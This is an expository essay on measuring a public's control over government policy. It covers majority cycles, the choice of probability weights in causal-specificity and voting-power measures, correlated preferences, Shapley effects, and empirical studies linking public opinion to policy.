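Some democratic theorists define a people's control of its government by what the government would do if the people's preferences were different. In Ingham's taxi example, the passenger's control depends on where the driver would go if the passenger wanted to go somewhere else. Ingham uses the example against the political scientist William Riker, who thought that the will of the people was an empty idea and that democracy requires only that voters can remove officials.

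Ingham imagines a country in which anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do. The candidates all agree about good policy, most citizens disagree with them, and none of the candidates cares about winning for its own sake. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will favor the same policies. Any majority can therefore decide who holds office, but policy would be the same whatever the voters wanted, so someone who looked only at the election rules would misjudge the voters' influence.

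Extending the taxi example to a whole public is harder, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a country must escalate a war, end it or continue as before. Of its 1,001 citizens, 334 rank the options from best to worst as escalate, end, continue; 334 as end, continue, escalate; and 333 as continue, escalate, end. Then 667 people prefer escalating to ending, 668 prefer ending to continuing, and 667 prefer continuing to escalating. Whatever the government does, about two thirds of its citizens would rather it had chosen a different option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as Condorcet's paradox.

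According to Ingham, an account of responsive government that covers such preference profiles has one of three unwelcome implications: the government treats citizens unequally, it sometimes picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, or it sometimes moves from one policy to another just after more people have come to prefer the first. A researcher who checks only whether the outcome changes would count that last response as influence, even though the people who changed their minds would rather the government had ignored them.

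Restricting the set to realistic preferences can remove the problem when the options lie on a single scale. If everyone has an ideal tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, the median voter's ideal rate beats every other rate in a majority vote. But when a legislature divides a budget among three or more purposes, and members like each division less the further it is from their own ideal, an option that beats all others almost never exists. Where one does exist, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove it. So the preferences that leave no such option aren't all far-fetched, and may be very close to the ones people actually have.

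Strong demands on control are hard to meet when the set of alternative preferences is wide. In *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, Ingham (2015) proves that if policy is subject to popular control as Pettit interprets it, and also responds positively when citizens' normative attitudes change, then a single person's attitudes determine policy, even though Pettit's theory is meant to describe control by the people.

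Ingham's own solution is to stop looking for one popular will. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) makes precise a sense in which majorities can have control even when no policy is safe from being outvoted. Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. In the vote between A and B, for example, any 501 people can get A if they all want A, and B if they all want B. Any two groups of 501 share at least one person, so they can never be united behind opposite policies, and each can have this power without taking it from the other.

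The vote contains more than 10²⁹⁹ such groups. Nearly all of them combine people who have no common interest and will never agree on anything important, but a few, such as everyone who rents a home, might well act together.

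## Weighting the possible preferences: the choice of probability distribution

Any measure of influence that averages over many preferences needs a probability for each one, so two researchers who consider the same alternative preferences can still report different amounts of influence if they choose different probabilities. Philosophers of biology have argued about how to choose such probabilities while trying to explain why biologists treat DNA as special among the causes in a cell. The options they discuss also apply to preferences, with few changes.

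### How specific is a cause?

A cell needs many things to make a protein, including enzymes and energy, but biologists single out DNA as the part that carries information. The philosophers Kenneth Waters and James Woodward built on Lewis's account of influence to explore the idea that DNA is a more specific cause than the others, much as a dimmer gives finer control over a lamp than an on/off switch.

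Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

E is the effect, and Ĉ is the cause when somebody sets its value from outside. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. Specificity is the amount by which setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

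The fruit-fly gene DSCAM shows how much measured influence depends on the choice of distribution. Cells copy a gene into RNA, cut pieces out of the copy and join up the rest. By cutting in different places, a process called alternative splicing, they can make up to 38,016 proteins from DSCAM. Griffiths and colleagues looked at the variation among neurons in one fly's brain. These cells all have the same DNA, so the specificity of DNA is 0 bits, while that of splicing is log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits.

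In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, the philosopher Marcel Weber objects to comparing causes by their actual variation, because the result depends heavily on the population studied. Even the figure of 15.2 bits assumes that all 38,016 versions are equally common, which is unlikely. If a few versions dominated, the figure would be lower.

Counting every possible variation causes the opposite problem. A gene of average length codes for a protein of 333 amino acids, each of which could be any of 20 kinds, so DNA would have a specificity of about 1,440 bits. But far-fetched possibilities would raise the specificity of splicing too. Weber imagines enzymes that recognise a different cutting site after every cut, which is physically possible but would never happen in a living cell.

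He proposes counting only biologically normal variation, which natural processes could produce with a non-negligible probability and which leaves the rest of the organism working as usual. Two point mutations in the same gene could easily occur within a few generations, which is enough to give DNA a specificity of about 24 bits, more than splicing. So switching from actual variation in the fly's brain to normal variation changes DNA from the less specific cause to the more specific one.

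### Three weightings of what people might want

A researcher who studies preferences can likewise give every conceivable preference the same weight, or weight preferences by how often people have held them or by how likely people are to come to hold them. Consider again the city whose planners only ever build roads or run buses. Suppose they build roads if residents want roads, and run buses if residents want anything else. A neighbouring city provides whichever of the five options its residents want. Nothing else affects either city's decision, so the specificity of residents' wishes equals the entropy of the outcome.

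| Weights on roads, buses, trams, ferries and cycle lanes | City that offers only roads or buses | City that offers all five |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 20% each | 0.72 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Past wishes: 90%, 10%, 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Plausible wishes: 40%, 40%, 20%, 0, 0 | 0.97 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Roads favoured: 50%, then 12.5% each | 1.00 bit | 2.00 bits |

If the weights come from past wishes, the two cities get the same score, as the two canteens did. The first and last rows both include all five options and differ only in their weights. Moving from equal weights to weights that favour roads lowers the neighbour's score and raises the restricted city's, because roads and buses are then equally likely.

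Weber's proposal corresponds to the row for plausible wishes, and it is harder to apply to a society than to a gene. Geneticists can measure how often mutations occur, but nobody has a comparable rate for changes of mind. Griffiths and colleagues also pointed out that what counts as normal depends on the timescale, which is at least as true of opinion. Weber's other condition is that the rest of the organism should keep working as usual. Applying this literally to a society would be a mistake, because it would exclude the wish to replace the system of government.

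### The chance that one vote decides

Researchers who study voting power must also choose a probability distribution, and for decades most of them treated every possible combination of votes as equally likely. This assumption underlies the Banzhaf measure, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, though L. S. Penrose had already published the idea in 1946. With n voters, each of the 2ⁿ combinations has probability 1/2ⁿ, as if each voter tossed a fair coin.

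Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain Penrose's reasoning in *A Priori Voting Power*. Powerful voters should often be on the winning side, but a voter whose vote never matters will still be on it half the time by luck. Penrose therefore measured power as 2r − 1, where r is the probability of being on the winning side. This measure equals the voter's chance of being decisive.

In 1958 the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes. Of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes, France is on the winning side in 42, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32, so their powers are 5/16, 3/16 and 0.

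Luxembourg's zero doesn't depend on how likely each combination is. The other members all had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. France's 5/16 does depend on the probabilities, and would rise to 3/8 if, for example, Germany and Italy always voted alike.

The probabilities matter far more in a large electorate. A's vote share moves in steps of 1/n, and a single vote decides the result only if the share is at 50%. The chance of that is approximately p(0.5)/n, where p(0.5) is the probability density of A's vote share at 50%, which is higher when a nearly even split is more likely.

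If each of a million voters tosses a fair coin to decide whether to vote for A, A's share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points. The density at 50% is then about 800, and the chance that one vote decides the election is about 8 in 10,000. If A's share is instead uncertain in the way that real elections are, with a normal distribution around 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the density is about 8 and the chance is about 8 in 1,000,000, a hundred times smaller.

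The gap grows with the electorate. Quadrupling the electorate to four million voters halves the chance under coin-flip voting, because the chance is proportional to 1/√n. In the other case it falls to a quarter, because the density stays the same and the chance is proportional to 1/n.

The choice of distribution also affects how responsive the public as a whole appears. Suppose a simple majority decides, and everyone becomes one percentage point more likely to support A. If the million people vote independently, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to near certainty. If A's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance rises only to about 58%.

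### What real elections show

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested coin-flip voting against election results. If people voted by flipping coins, the winner's margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so large elections would usually be very close. The researchers fitted the curve c × n^α to the margins in every American state in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The exponent α would be −0.5 under coin-flip voting and 0 if the margin didn't depend on the number of voters. The best fit was −0.16.

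They repeated the analysis for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, and α was closer to 0 than to −0.5 in each case. Across all the data, α was around −0.1, which implies that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly as n^−0.9, close to 1/n.

National and regional swings move many voters in the same direction at once, so a large state isn't made up of many independent small ones. Gelman and colleagues checked this by removing the national swing from each presidential election and shuffling the 435 congressional districts at random into imaginary states. In these data the best-fitting α was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin-flip voting predicts.

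The difference matters for allocating votes in bodies such as the Electoral College or the Council of Ministers. A citizen's power is the chance of deciding their state's result multiplied by the chance that the state decides the overall result. The second chance is roughly proportional to the state's number of votes. Under coin-flip voting, if votes are proportional to population, a citizen of a state with 100 times the population has ten times as much power. Penrose therefore argued that a nation of 400 million should have only ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. Under the 1/n rule it should have 100 times as many, and under the n^−0.9 pattern about 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this last figure and conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair.

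### Does a measure of the rules need realistic voters?

Felsenthal and Machover defend giving every combination of votes equal weight on the grounds that an a priori measure describes the rules and not the voters. They argue that someone designing a constitution should go behind a "veil of ignorance" and disregard everything known about the voters' interests, alliances and diplomatic skill, in order to find out how much power the rule itself gives each member. They compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't promise that everyone will do equally well. With information about the voters set aside, they see no reason to treat any combination of votes as more likely than another.

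A well-known weakness of this principle of indifference is that, when the possibilities form a continuum, the probabilities depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a researcher knows only that support for a policy lies between 10% and 90%. If every percentage is equally likely, the chance that support is above 80% is 12.5%. If every value of the log-odds is equally likely, it is 18.5%. The researcher is equally ignorant in both cases, so ignorance alone can't justify either number. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the principle can lead to contradictions here, but consider it safe when there are finitely many distinct possibilities that can't be subdivided, such as the 2ⁿ combinations of votes.

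Even then, someone has to choose which outcomes to treat as equally likely. They could choose vote totals instead of combinations of votes. The chance that one of 1,001 voters is decisive would then be 1 in 1,001, compared with about 1 in 40 under coin-flip voting, and it would fall in proportion to 1/n as the number of voters n grows. Felsenthal and Machover could answer that each total can be subdivided into the combinations that produce it, but this doesn't show that people's preferences are unrelated. Gelman and colleagues also point out that treating all voters equally isn't the same as treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Their model treats voters alike while allowing their votes to be correlated.

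Gelman and colleagues don't object to a priori rules, and they agree that a constitution shouldn't depend on which party is popular in Utah. They ask only that such a rule be appropriate on average in the real world. They found large swings in every electoral system they examined, so they regard swings as a stable feature of elections that a designer should take into account.

Gelman and colleagues have the better argument about how much power an individual citizen has in a large electorate. The square-root recommendation is meant to make real citizens equally powerful, and it fails to do that if real elections don't behave like coin tosses. Felsenthal and Machover also say that equal weights give the best long-term estimate of actual power when the future is unknown. That is hard to accept for mass elections, because we know the pattern of margins even if we don't know future results.

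But the evidence comes from elections with thousands or millions of voters, so it is weak evidence about how ministers from six countries will vote. It also doesn't affect findings that depend only on the voting rules. Luxembourg was powerless in 1958 under any distribution, and Felsenthal and Machover are right that one can discover this without knowing anything about its politics. Equal weights are still a useful benchmark for comparing rules, as long as nobody treats the resulting number as the chance that a real person's vote will count.

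### Using the most favourable distribution

Another approach avoids choosing a distribution by calculating the result for the most favourable one. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that its input can convey about its output, whatever the probabilities of the inputs. Klyubin and colleagues used this idea in 2005 to define an agent's "empowerment" as the capacity of the channel from its actions to the resulting states of the world:

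𝔈 = max I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the resulting state and the maximum is over all probability distributions of actions. Apart from this maximum, it is the same quantity as causal specificity.

Applied to preferences instead of actions, the measure gives the city that offers only roads or buses a score of 1 bit and its neighbour 2.32 bits, whatever their residents have wanted in the past. A public under military rulers who always impose A scores 0. The measure also handles chance. Voters whom a court overrules one time in a hundred score about 0.96 bits out of a possible 1, although no coalition of them is decisive for A.

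The drawback is that people's preferences may never come close to the most favourable distribution. A majority rule and a rule under which B needs 95% of the votes both score 1 bit, because a large enough shift in opinion would change the outcome under either. Capacity also counts outcomes without regard to their importance. A government that lets residents choose among 64 colours for the buses, and decides everything else itself, gives them 6 bits of empowerment, while one that lets them choose between war and peace gives them 1 bit.

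Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals. They want a measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase without having to guess what people want, since goals change and are hard to infer. In their model a goal is a set of states of the world in which a person would have got what they wanted. For each possible goal g, they estimate C_g, the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

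I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2 and no delay, two goals that a person is certain to attain add 2 to the sum, whereas four goals with a 50% chance each add only 1.

Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on how people would behave, including the mistakes they would make. An option adds little to people's power if hardly anyone could work out how to use it. Adding an unattainable goal to the list does not change the score, so the score depends on how much people can get rather than on the share of their possible wishes they can fulfil.

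Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores I into a population score, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people and ξ is positive. With ξ set to 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the combined score is about −0.09. The formula therefore puts most weight on the people with the least power.

The measure also weights all goals equally, so the result depends on how one divides up the list of goals. Suppose a school leaver can choose between a job and further study, which gives her 1 bit of power. If the list instead names eight jobs she could get, she has nine attainable goals and about 3.2 bits, although her prospects have not changed. Equal weights also make stopping a war count for no more than repainting a bus shelter. Heitzig and Potham's argument is theoretical, and they leave estimating the measure at scale and testing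 it to a companion paper.

### Testing how much the weights matter

When no weighting is clearly right, a researcher can at least test how much the result depends on the choice. The simplest way is to repeat the analysis with several distributions, but this usually takes many more model runs, and the researcher has to think of the alternatives. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) presents a method that needs no additional runs. It applies to Sobol indices, which measure the share of an outcome's variance due to each input. The paper cites earlier work in which changing the distributions of individual inputs changed the ranking of the indices.

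Their method starts from the runs that produced the original index. It divides the range of possible inputs into boxes and estimates, for each box, whether giving it more probability would raise or lower the index. It then adds probability to some boxes and takes it from others, in the combination that changes the index most, and rescales the total to 1. It recalculates the index by reweighting the existing runs. The researcher chooses the size of the shift and can try many sizes with almost no extra computation, stopping when the estimates become too noisy. The companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), adapts the method to inputs that are independent of one another but whose individual distributions are uncertain.

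One can try the same idea by hand on the 1,001 voters and the court, whose total indices were 99% and 2% when support for A ranged evenly from 30% to 70%. Shifting probability towards A's winning range lowers the voters' index only slowly. When A has a majority 95% of the time instead of half the time, the voters' index is still 84% and the court's is 17%, so a researcher could reasonably call the original conclusion robust.

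However, reweighting can't add probability where the original distribution has none. The voters' index of 0 for support between 55% and 65% would stay at 0 under every reweighting, so it would look robust.

Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with a wide range and putting more probability near the best estimate. For the voters, this could be a normal distribution centred on 60% support with a standard deviation of 5 points. A would then lose its majority about 2% of the time, and the voters' index would be about 70% and the court's about 31%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the voters' index would be about 38% and the court's about 62%. A one-point difference in the assumed spread of opinion, which few polls could settle, would therefore change whether the voters or the court appeared to have more influence.

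## Preferences that change independently and preferences that change together

If the 1,001 voters made up their minds independently, each with a 60% chance of supporting A, support for A would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points, well below the 4 or 5 points in the court example. The standard deviation rises to 5 points if the correlation between any two people's votes is about 0.01, which is too weak to notice by comparing neighbours. Because even slight correlation has a large effect on the total, a researcher who imagines people changing their minds has to state whether they do so independently or together.

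### Three ways for 200 people to change sides

In the first version, each of the 1,001 people has a 20% chance of switching sides, independently of everyone else, so about 200 people switch. A loses about 120 of its 601 supporters, gains about 80 of its 400 opponents, and wins with about 561 votes. The chance that A loses is about one in a million. Random switching shrinks A's lead because A has more supporters to lose than opponents to win over, but A's expected vote stays above half as long as each person is more likely to stay than to switch.

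In the second version, 200 supporters of A from one subgroup, such as the workers in a local industry, switch to B. In the third, the whole public becomes less favorable to A, and its 200 least committed supporters, who live all over the country, switch to B. Nobody switches from B to A in either version, so A ends up with 401 votes and loses. A would have lost even if only 101 people had switched.

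In a single vote of the whole public, the subgroup's change and the common change have the same result, but they can have different results when votes are counted by district. Suppose the 1,001 people live in eleven districts of 91 voters, and A needs a majority in at least six districts to win. A has 55 supporters in seven districts and 54 in the other four. If the 200 workers live in four of the districts, 50 in each, A loses those four but wins the other seven, and so wins overall. If 200 supporters switch evenly across the country, A loses about 18 votes in every district and wins none of them.

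| Who changes sides | Votes for A afterwards | Result of one vote by everyone | Result by districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 people at random | About 561 | A wins | A almost certainly wins |
| 200 supporters of A in four districts | 401 | B wins | A wins seven districts of eleven |
| 200 supporters of A, spread evenly | 401 | B wins | B wins all eleven districts |

A smaller subgroup in the right districts could do more. If nine or ten supporters in each of six districts switched, those 56 people would defeat A.

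### Random switching in an evenly split public

Independent changes matter more when the vote is close. Suppose that each person in a very large public is equally likely to favour A or B, and that each then switches sides independently with probability 5%. The majority result changes in about 14% of cases. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, gives the classical formula for the limit as the number of voters grows:

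P(result changes) = (1/π) arccos(1 − 2ε),

where ε is the probability that each vote flips.

The formula has a geometric explanation. A's lead over B before the switching and its lead afterwards both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 1 − 2ε. They behave like the horizontal position of a random point on a plane before and after a rotation around the origin by an angle α, where cos α = 1 − 2ε. The winner changes when the rotation carries the point across the vertical axis, which happens if the point started in one of two wedges, each of angle α. The probability is therefore 2α out of 360 degrees. With ε at 5%, α is about 26 degrees, so the probability that the winner changes is about 14%.

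With a million voters, A's total is typically about 500 votes away from half. The 50,000 people who switch mostly cancel one another out, so A's total typically changes by a little over 200 votes, which is usually too few to change the winner. But moving just 2,000 people from the winning side to the losing side would almost always reverse the result.

If one person decides everything, the same random switching changes the result in 5% of cases. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) also considers an electoral college of equal states, where each state votes as a block for its own majority's choice. By its formula, the result changes in about 25% of cases when there are many large states. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) discusses the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem. Roughly, it states that majority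 voting is the least likely to change its result in this way among rules that favour neither option and give no single voter much influence.

A high response to random switching is not a sign of influence. Suppose A wins whenever the number of its supporters is odd. In a large public, 5% random switching would then change the result about half the time, far more often than under majority rule. Yet A would lose when 1,000 of the 1,001 people wanted it. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) treats random flips as corrupted votes, which a good voting method should withstand, and that seems right here too. Independent switching mostly tests how much noise affects the result, whereas a change that many people share tests whether they can get something different when they want it.

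### Why individual influence doesn't add up

One person can have negligible influence over a result that the public as a whole fully controls, because the result may change only if many people switch together. Adding up 1,001 measurements, each of a different person switching alone, leaves out the effect of people switching together.

The sum of individual members' power can also vary while the group's power stays the same. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a committee of nine whose members vote as if by coin flips. Under simple majority, each has a 27.3% chance of being decisive, and the nine chances add up to about 2.5. If five members agree to vote as a bloc for whatever most of them prefer, each of the five has a 37.5% chance, the other four have no chance, and the sum falls to about 1.9. If the committee picks one member at random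 to decide, each has a one in nine chance, and the sum is 1. In all three arrangements, the nine members get whatever they unanimously want.

Gelman's example also shows why a subgroup might coordinate. The five members of the bloc gain power, but average power across the committee falls. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone has a reason to join a bloc but everyone can end up with less power if they all do.

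### Variance shares when preferences are correlated

The effects that Sobol indices measure may not add up to the outcome's variance either. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that, for independent inputs, the first-order effects add up to at most the outcome's variance and the total effects to at least that much. When preferences are correlated, these bounds can fail.

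Suppose a city sets its transport budget at the average of what residents of its north and south banks want. Both banks' wishes follow bell curves with the same variance, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Knowing what the north wants also reveals much about what the south wants, so each bank's first-order index is 0.9, and the two add up to 1.8. To calculate the north's total index, a researcher holds the south's wishes fixed, which leaves the north's little room to vary. The total index is therefore 0.1 for each bank.

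A total index is supposed to equal the first-order index plus any interactions, so the interaction here would have to be −0.8. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) points out that such negative values cast doubt on whether the indices are percentages of variance.

Shapley effects avoid negative shares. They adapt a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) credits the definition to the statistician Art Owen, who published it in 2014. Song, Nelson and Staum developed the theory and ways to compute it in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Suppose we learn the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the extra share of the variance it explains when we learn it, and its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible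 orders. In the city, each bank explains 0.9 of the variance if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5.

Shapley effects always add up to 1. When three people vote independently, each has a Shapley effect of ⅓, which is the person's first-order index of ¼ plus a third of the ¼ that belongs to all three jointly. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) explains that the method divides a group's mutual contribution, whether it comes from correlation or interaction, among the individual inputs.

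That is a reasonable way to share credit for explaining the budget, but it can assign influence to people who have none. Suppose the city follows the north bank's wishes exactly and ignores the south's. Because the south's wishes resemble the north's, they still explain 64% of the variance when they come first, and nothing when they come second. Averaging the two gives the south bank a Shapley effect of 0.32, although nothing it wants affects the budget. It is in the same position as the little brother who happened to like what the voting boys chose.

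Researchers have proposed alternatives, including the indices in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) reports that a limitation of Shapley effects has motivated more indices. But a researcher measuring influence can avoid much of this difficulty by changing one bank's wishes while holding the other's fixed. Under the averaging rule, if the north alone wants £1 million more, the budget rises by £500,000, however strongly the two banks' wishes are correlated. If both want £1 million more, it rises by £1 million. The correlation affects how often each change occurs, which the researcher can report separately.

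### Voting power when votes are correlated

Correlation also affects the chance that one vote decides the outcome. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) calculates the error in the Banzhaf measure that results from assuming every combination of votes is equally likely. Suppose five people decide by majority and one of them votes independently of the rest. She is decisive if the other four split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time when they vote independently. If the correlation between any two of the four is 0.2, it happens only 22.5% of the time, because broad agreement becomes more common. Negative correlation, as between rivals, makes close votes more common and so raises her chance of being decisive.

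When the number of voters n is odd and each is equally likely to vote either way, the Banzhaf measure is too high by a fraction c(n − 1)/2 of its value, where c is the correlation. The formula works only for small correlations. With 1,001 voters, the error reaches 100% at a correlation of 0.002, and beyond that the formula would make some probabilities negative. Correlations between pairs also don't determine how likely each combination of votes is, so Kaniovski picks, from the distributions that fit them, the one closest to independent voting.

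Kaniovski and Das (2014), in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, simulated all voting games with up to six players. They found that the Banzhaf measure and its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index, tend to overestimate power when votes are positively correlated. The Shapley–Shubik index was usually closer to a voter's actual chance of being decisive, and they recommend it for studying power after a constitution is in place.

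But a low chance of being decisive may not mean little influence. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic: voting power when voters' independence is not assumed*, describes five people who decide by majority but never split three to two. The other twelve combinations of votes are equally likely. Each person's chance of being decisive is therefore zero, but Machover thinks it would be absurd to call all five powerless.

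Counting how often each person is on the winning side doesn't measure influence, because a voter whose vote never matters would score as highly as a dictator if the two always agreed. Machover suspects that the usual concept of power is "too individualistic" for voters who don't act independently.

Kaniovski's *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* keeps to the narrower definition of voting power as the probability of casting a decisive vote, which depends on the opportunities that other voters create. On this definition, it is consistent to say that the five people have no voting power, but we then can't use voting power to determine whether they control the result.

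Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, accepts that each of the five is powerless alone and extends the measure to groups. A group is critical if its members could have changed the result by voting differently. In Machover's example, any pair is critical half the time and any three people always are. Beisbart also gives each person powers of different ranks. A person's power of rank 3, for example, is the probability of belonging to some critical group of three. A supporter of A among the 1,001 voters has no power until rank 101, because the margin is 101. Beisbart finds that adding up the ranks gives no meaningful total, but they show how much cooperation a person would need to change the result.

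Neither approach accounts for why votes are correlated. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, show that this matters with an example of three US Supreme Court justices who decide by majority. Scalia and Thomas vote the same way 90% of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently. They measure a justice's influence as the difference between the chance that a proposal passes when the justice votes no and the chance that it would have passed if the justice had voted yes, averaged with the reverse comparison for when the justice votes yes.

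Suppose first that Thomas follows Scalia. If Scalia votes no, the proposal passes only if both of the others vote yes, with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If he had voted yes, Thomas would probably have voted yes too, and the proposal would have passed 95% of the time. Scalia's influence is therefore 0.9. If Thomas had changed his vote, Scalia would not have followed, so Thomas's influence is 0.5. Ginsburg's is 0.1, because she can decide the result only when the other two disagree.

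Now suppose that Scalia and Thomas agree equally often because they share an ideology, and neither follows the other. The voting records are the same as before, but Scalia's influence falls to 0.5, the same as Thomas's. To find the direction of influence, Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or running an experiment that changes one person's vote. If some people's preferences follow a leader's, a counterfactual change in the leader's preferences should include the changes it would cause in theirs, but a change in a follower's preferences should not change the leader's.

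### Do people change their minds together?

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, studied 1,128 policy questions that American surveys had asked at least twice. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by 6 percentage points, the amount needed to be reasonably sure that a change wasn't sampling error. They traced nearly all of the 556 significant changes to social change, major events or new information, which many people experience at the same time.

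These figures don't rule out independent switching, because changes that cancel out don't show up in the totals. Page and Shapiro do argue that collective opinion is more than people answering at random, because random answers would tend to split evenly, while real questions often produce lopsided majorities.

The preferences of different groups also tend to change at the same time. *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation* finds that the spending preferences of American income groups largely move together, a pattern it calls "parallel publics", which is also a chapter title in Page and Shapiro's book *The Rational Public* (1992). Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports a similar result from many randomised experiments. When supporters and opponents of a policy receive the same information, both groups move slightly in its direction by about the same amount, so they remain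 about as far apart as before.

Coppock warns that claiming this always happens would be far too broad. The experiments also give people the same information, whereas outside them groups may read different news. Coppock thinks this difference, along with cues about what one's own group believes, is a likely reason why groups disagree. A subgroup could therefore change its mind alone because it heard something others didn't, even if everyone would have responded to it in the same way.

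A common shift thus seems the most realistic way for a whole public to change what it wants. A loses its majority among the 1,001 voters after a shift of just over 10 points. In Page and Shapiro's data, 44% of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points, so a shift that large is unusual for most questions but has happened often. Replacing A under the rule that requires 95% of the votes would take a shift of 55 points, but even changes of 20 or 30 points made up only 13% of the significant ones and usually took many years.

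Changes in a single subgroup's preferences are still worth testing, especially where districts or lobbying give some groups more weight than others. But past data offer few direct tests. When groups' preferences move in parallel, a government that responded to only one group would appear to respond to all of them.

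## What research on public opinion and policy shows

Political scientists have compared public opinion with government policy since at least the 1960s. They seldom work through counterfactuals. Instead they collect polls, record what governments did, and fit a line:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e.

Preferences measures what people want, Policy measures what the government does, and e is everything else that affects policy. The slope, β, is the difference in policy that goes with a one-unit difference in preferences, and most researchers in the field use it to measure responsiveness. The intercept, α, is the policy the line predicts when Preferences is zero.

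Suppose that people in three provinces want their governments to spend £10 million, £20 million and £30 million on flood defences. If the governments spend £15 million, £25 million and £35 million, a line fitted to actual spending against preferred spending has a slope of 1 and an intercept of £5 million. Every province spends more than its people want, but the differences in spending between provinces match the differences in what people want. If each government spends £20 million, the slope is 0 and the intercept is £20 million, even though people in the second province get exactly what they want. Spending matches preferences in every province only if the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

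The slope shows how spending would change if people wanted more, and so measures influence, only when the factors in e are unrelated to what people want. A counterfactual preference change holds the other factors, Z, fixed, but in the regression those factors are part of e and differ between provinces. If people in rich provinces want more flood defences and their governments can also afford more, spending will rise with preferences even if preferences have no effect on officials' decisions.

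### When opinion changes, does policy change too?

Following one issue over time removes some of these differences, because the researcher compares a country with itself. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, gives the example of asking whether spending on space exploration declines when public support for that spending declines.

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in public opinion with changes in policy in the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found considerable agreement between the two, especially when the change in opinion was large, lasted, and concerned an issue that mattered to people. They call this agreement congruence, but it doesn't show that policy matched what the public wanted. A government that cut the space budget by 1% after support for it had halved would have moved in the same direction as the public, but might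 still be spending far more than the public wanted.

If governments follow majorities, we would expect policy to agree more strongly with public opinion after large shifts in opinion, because these often turn a minority into a majority and small shifts seldom do. But the stronger agreement could have other explanations. Sampling error can exaggerate a small shift or make it appear to go the other way, while a large shift is much harder to mistake. Large shifts also tend to follow wars, recessions and other events that affect politicians directly. If a rival country launched a satellite, voters and ministers might both want a bigger space programme, and spending would rise along with opinion even if ministers ignored voters.

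Page and Shapiro present evidence that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They nonetheless advise caution about concluding that American government is responsive across the board. The voters had influence if the satellite changed their minds and they then changed the ministers' minds, but not if it changed both groups' minds separately. A shift in opinion before a change in spending is some evidence that the voters had influence, but ministers may take longer to act than voters take to answer a poll.

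### The claim that only affluent people's preferences count

Gilens compared policies with one another instead of following each one over time. He collected survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about 1,779 proposed changes in American policy. For each proposed change, he fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. He then checked whether the government made the change within four years of the survey.

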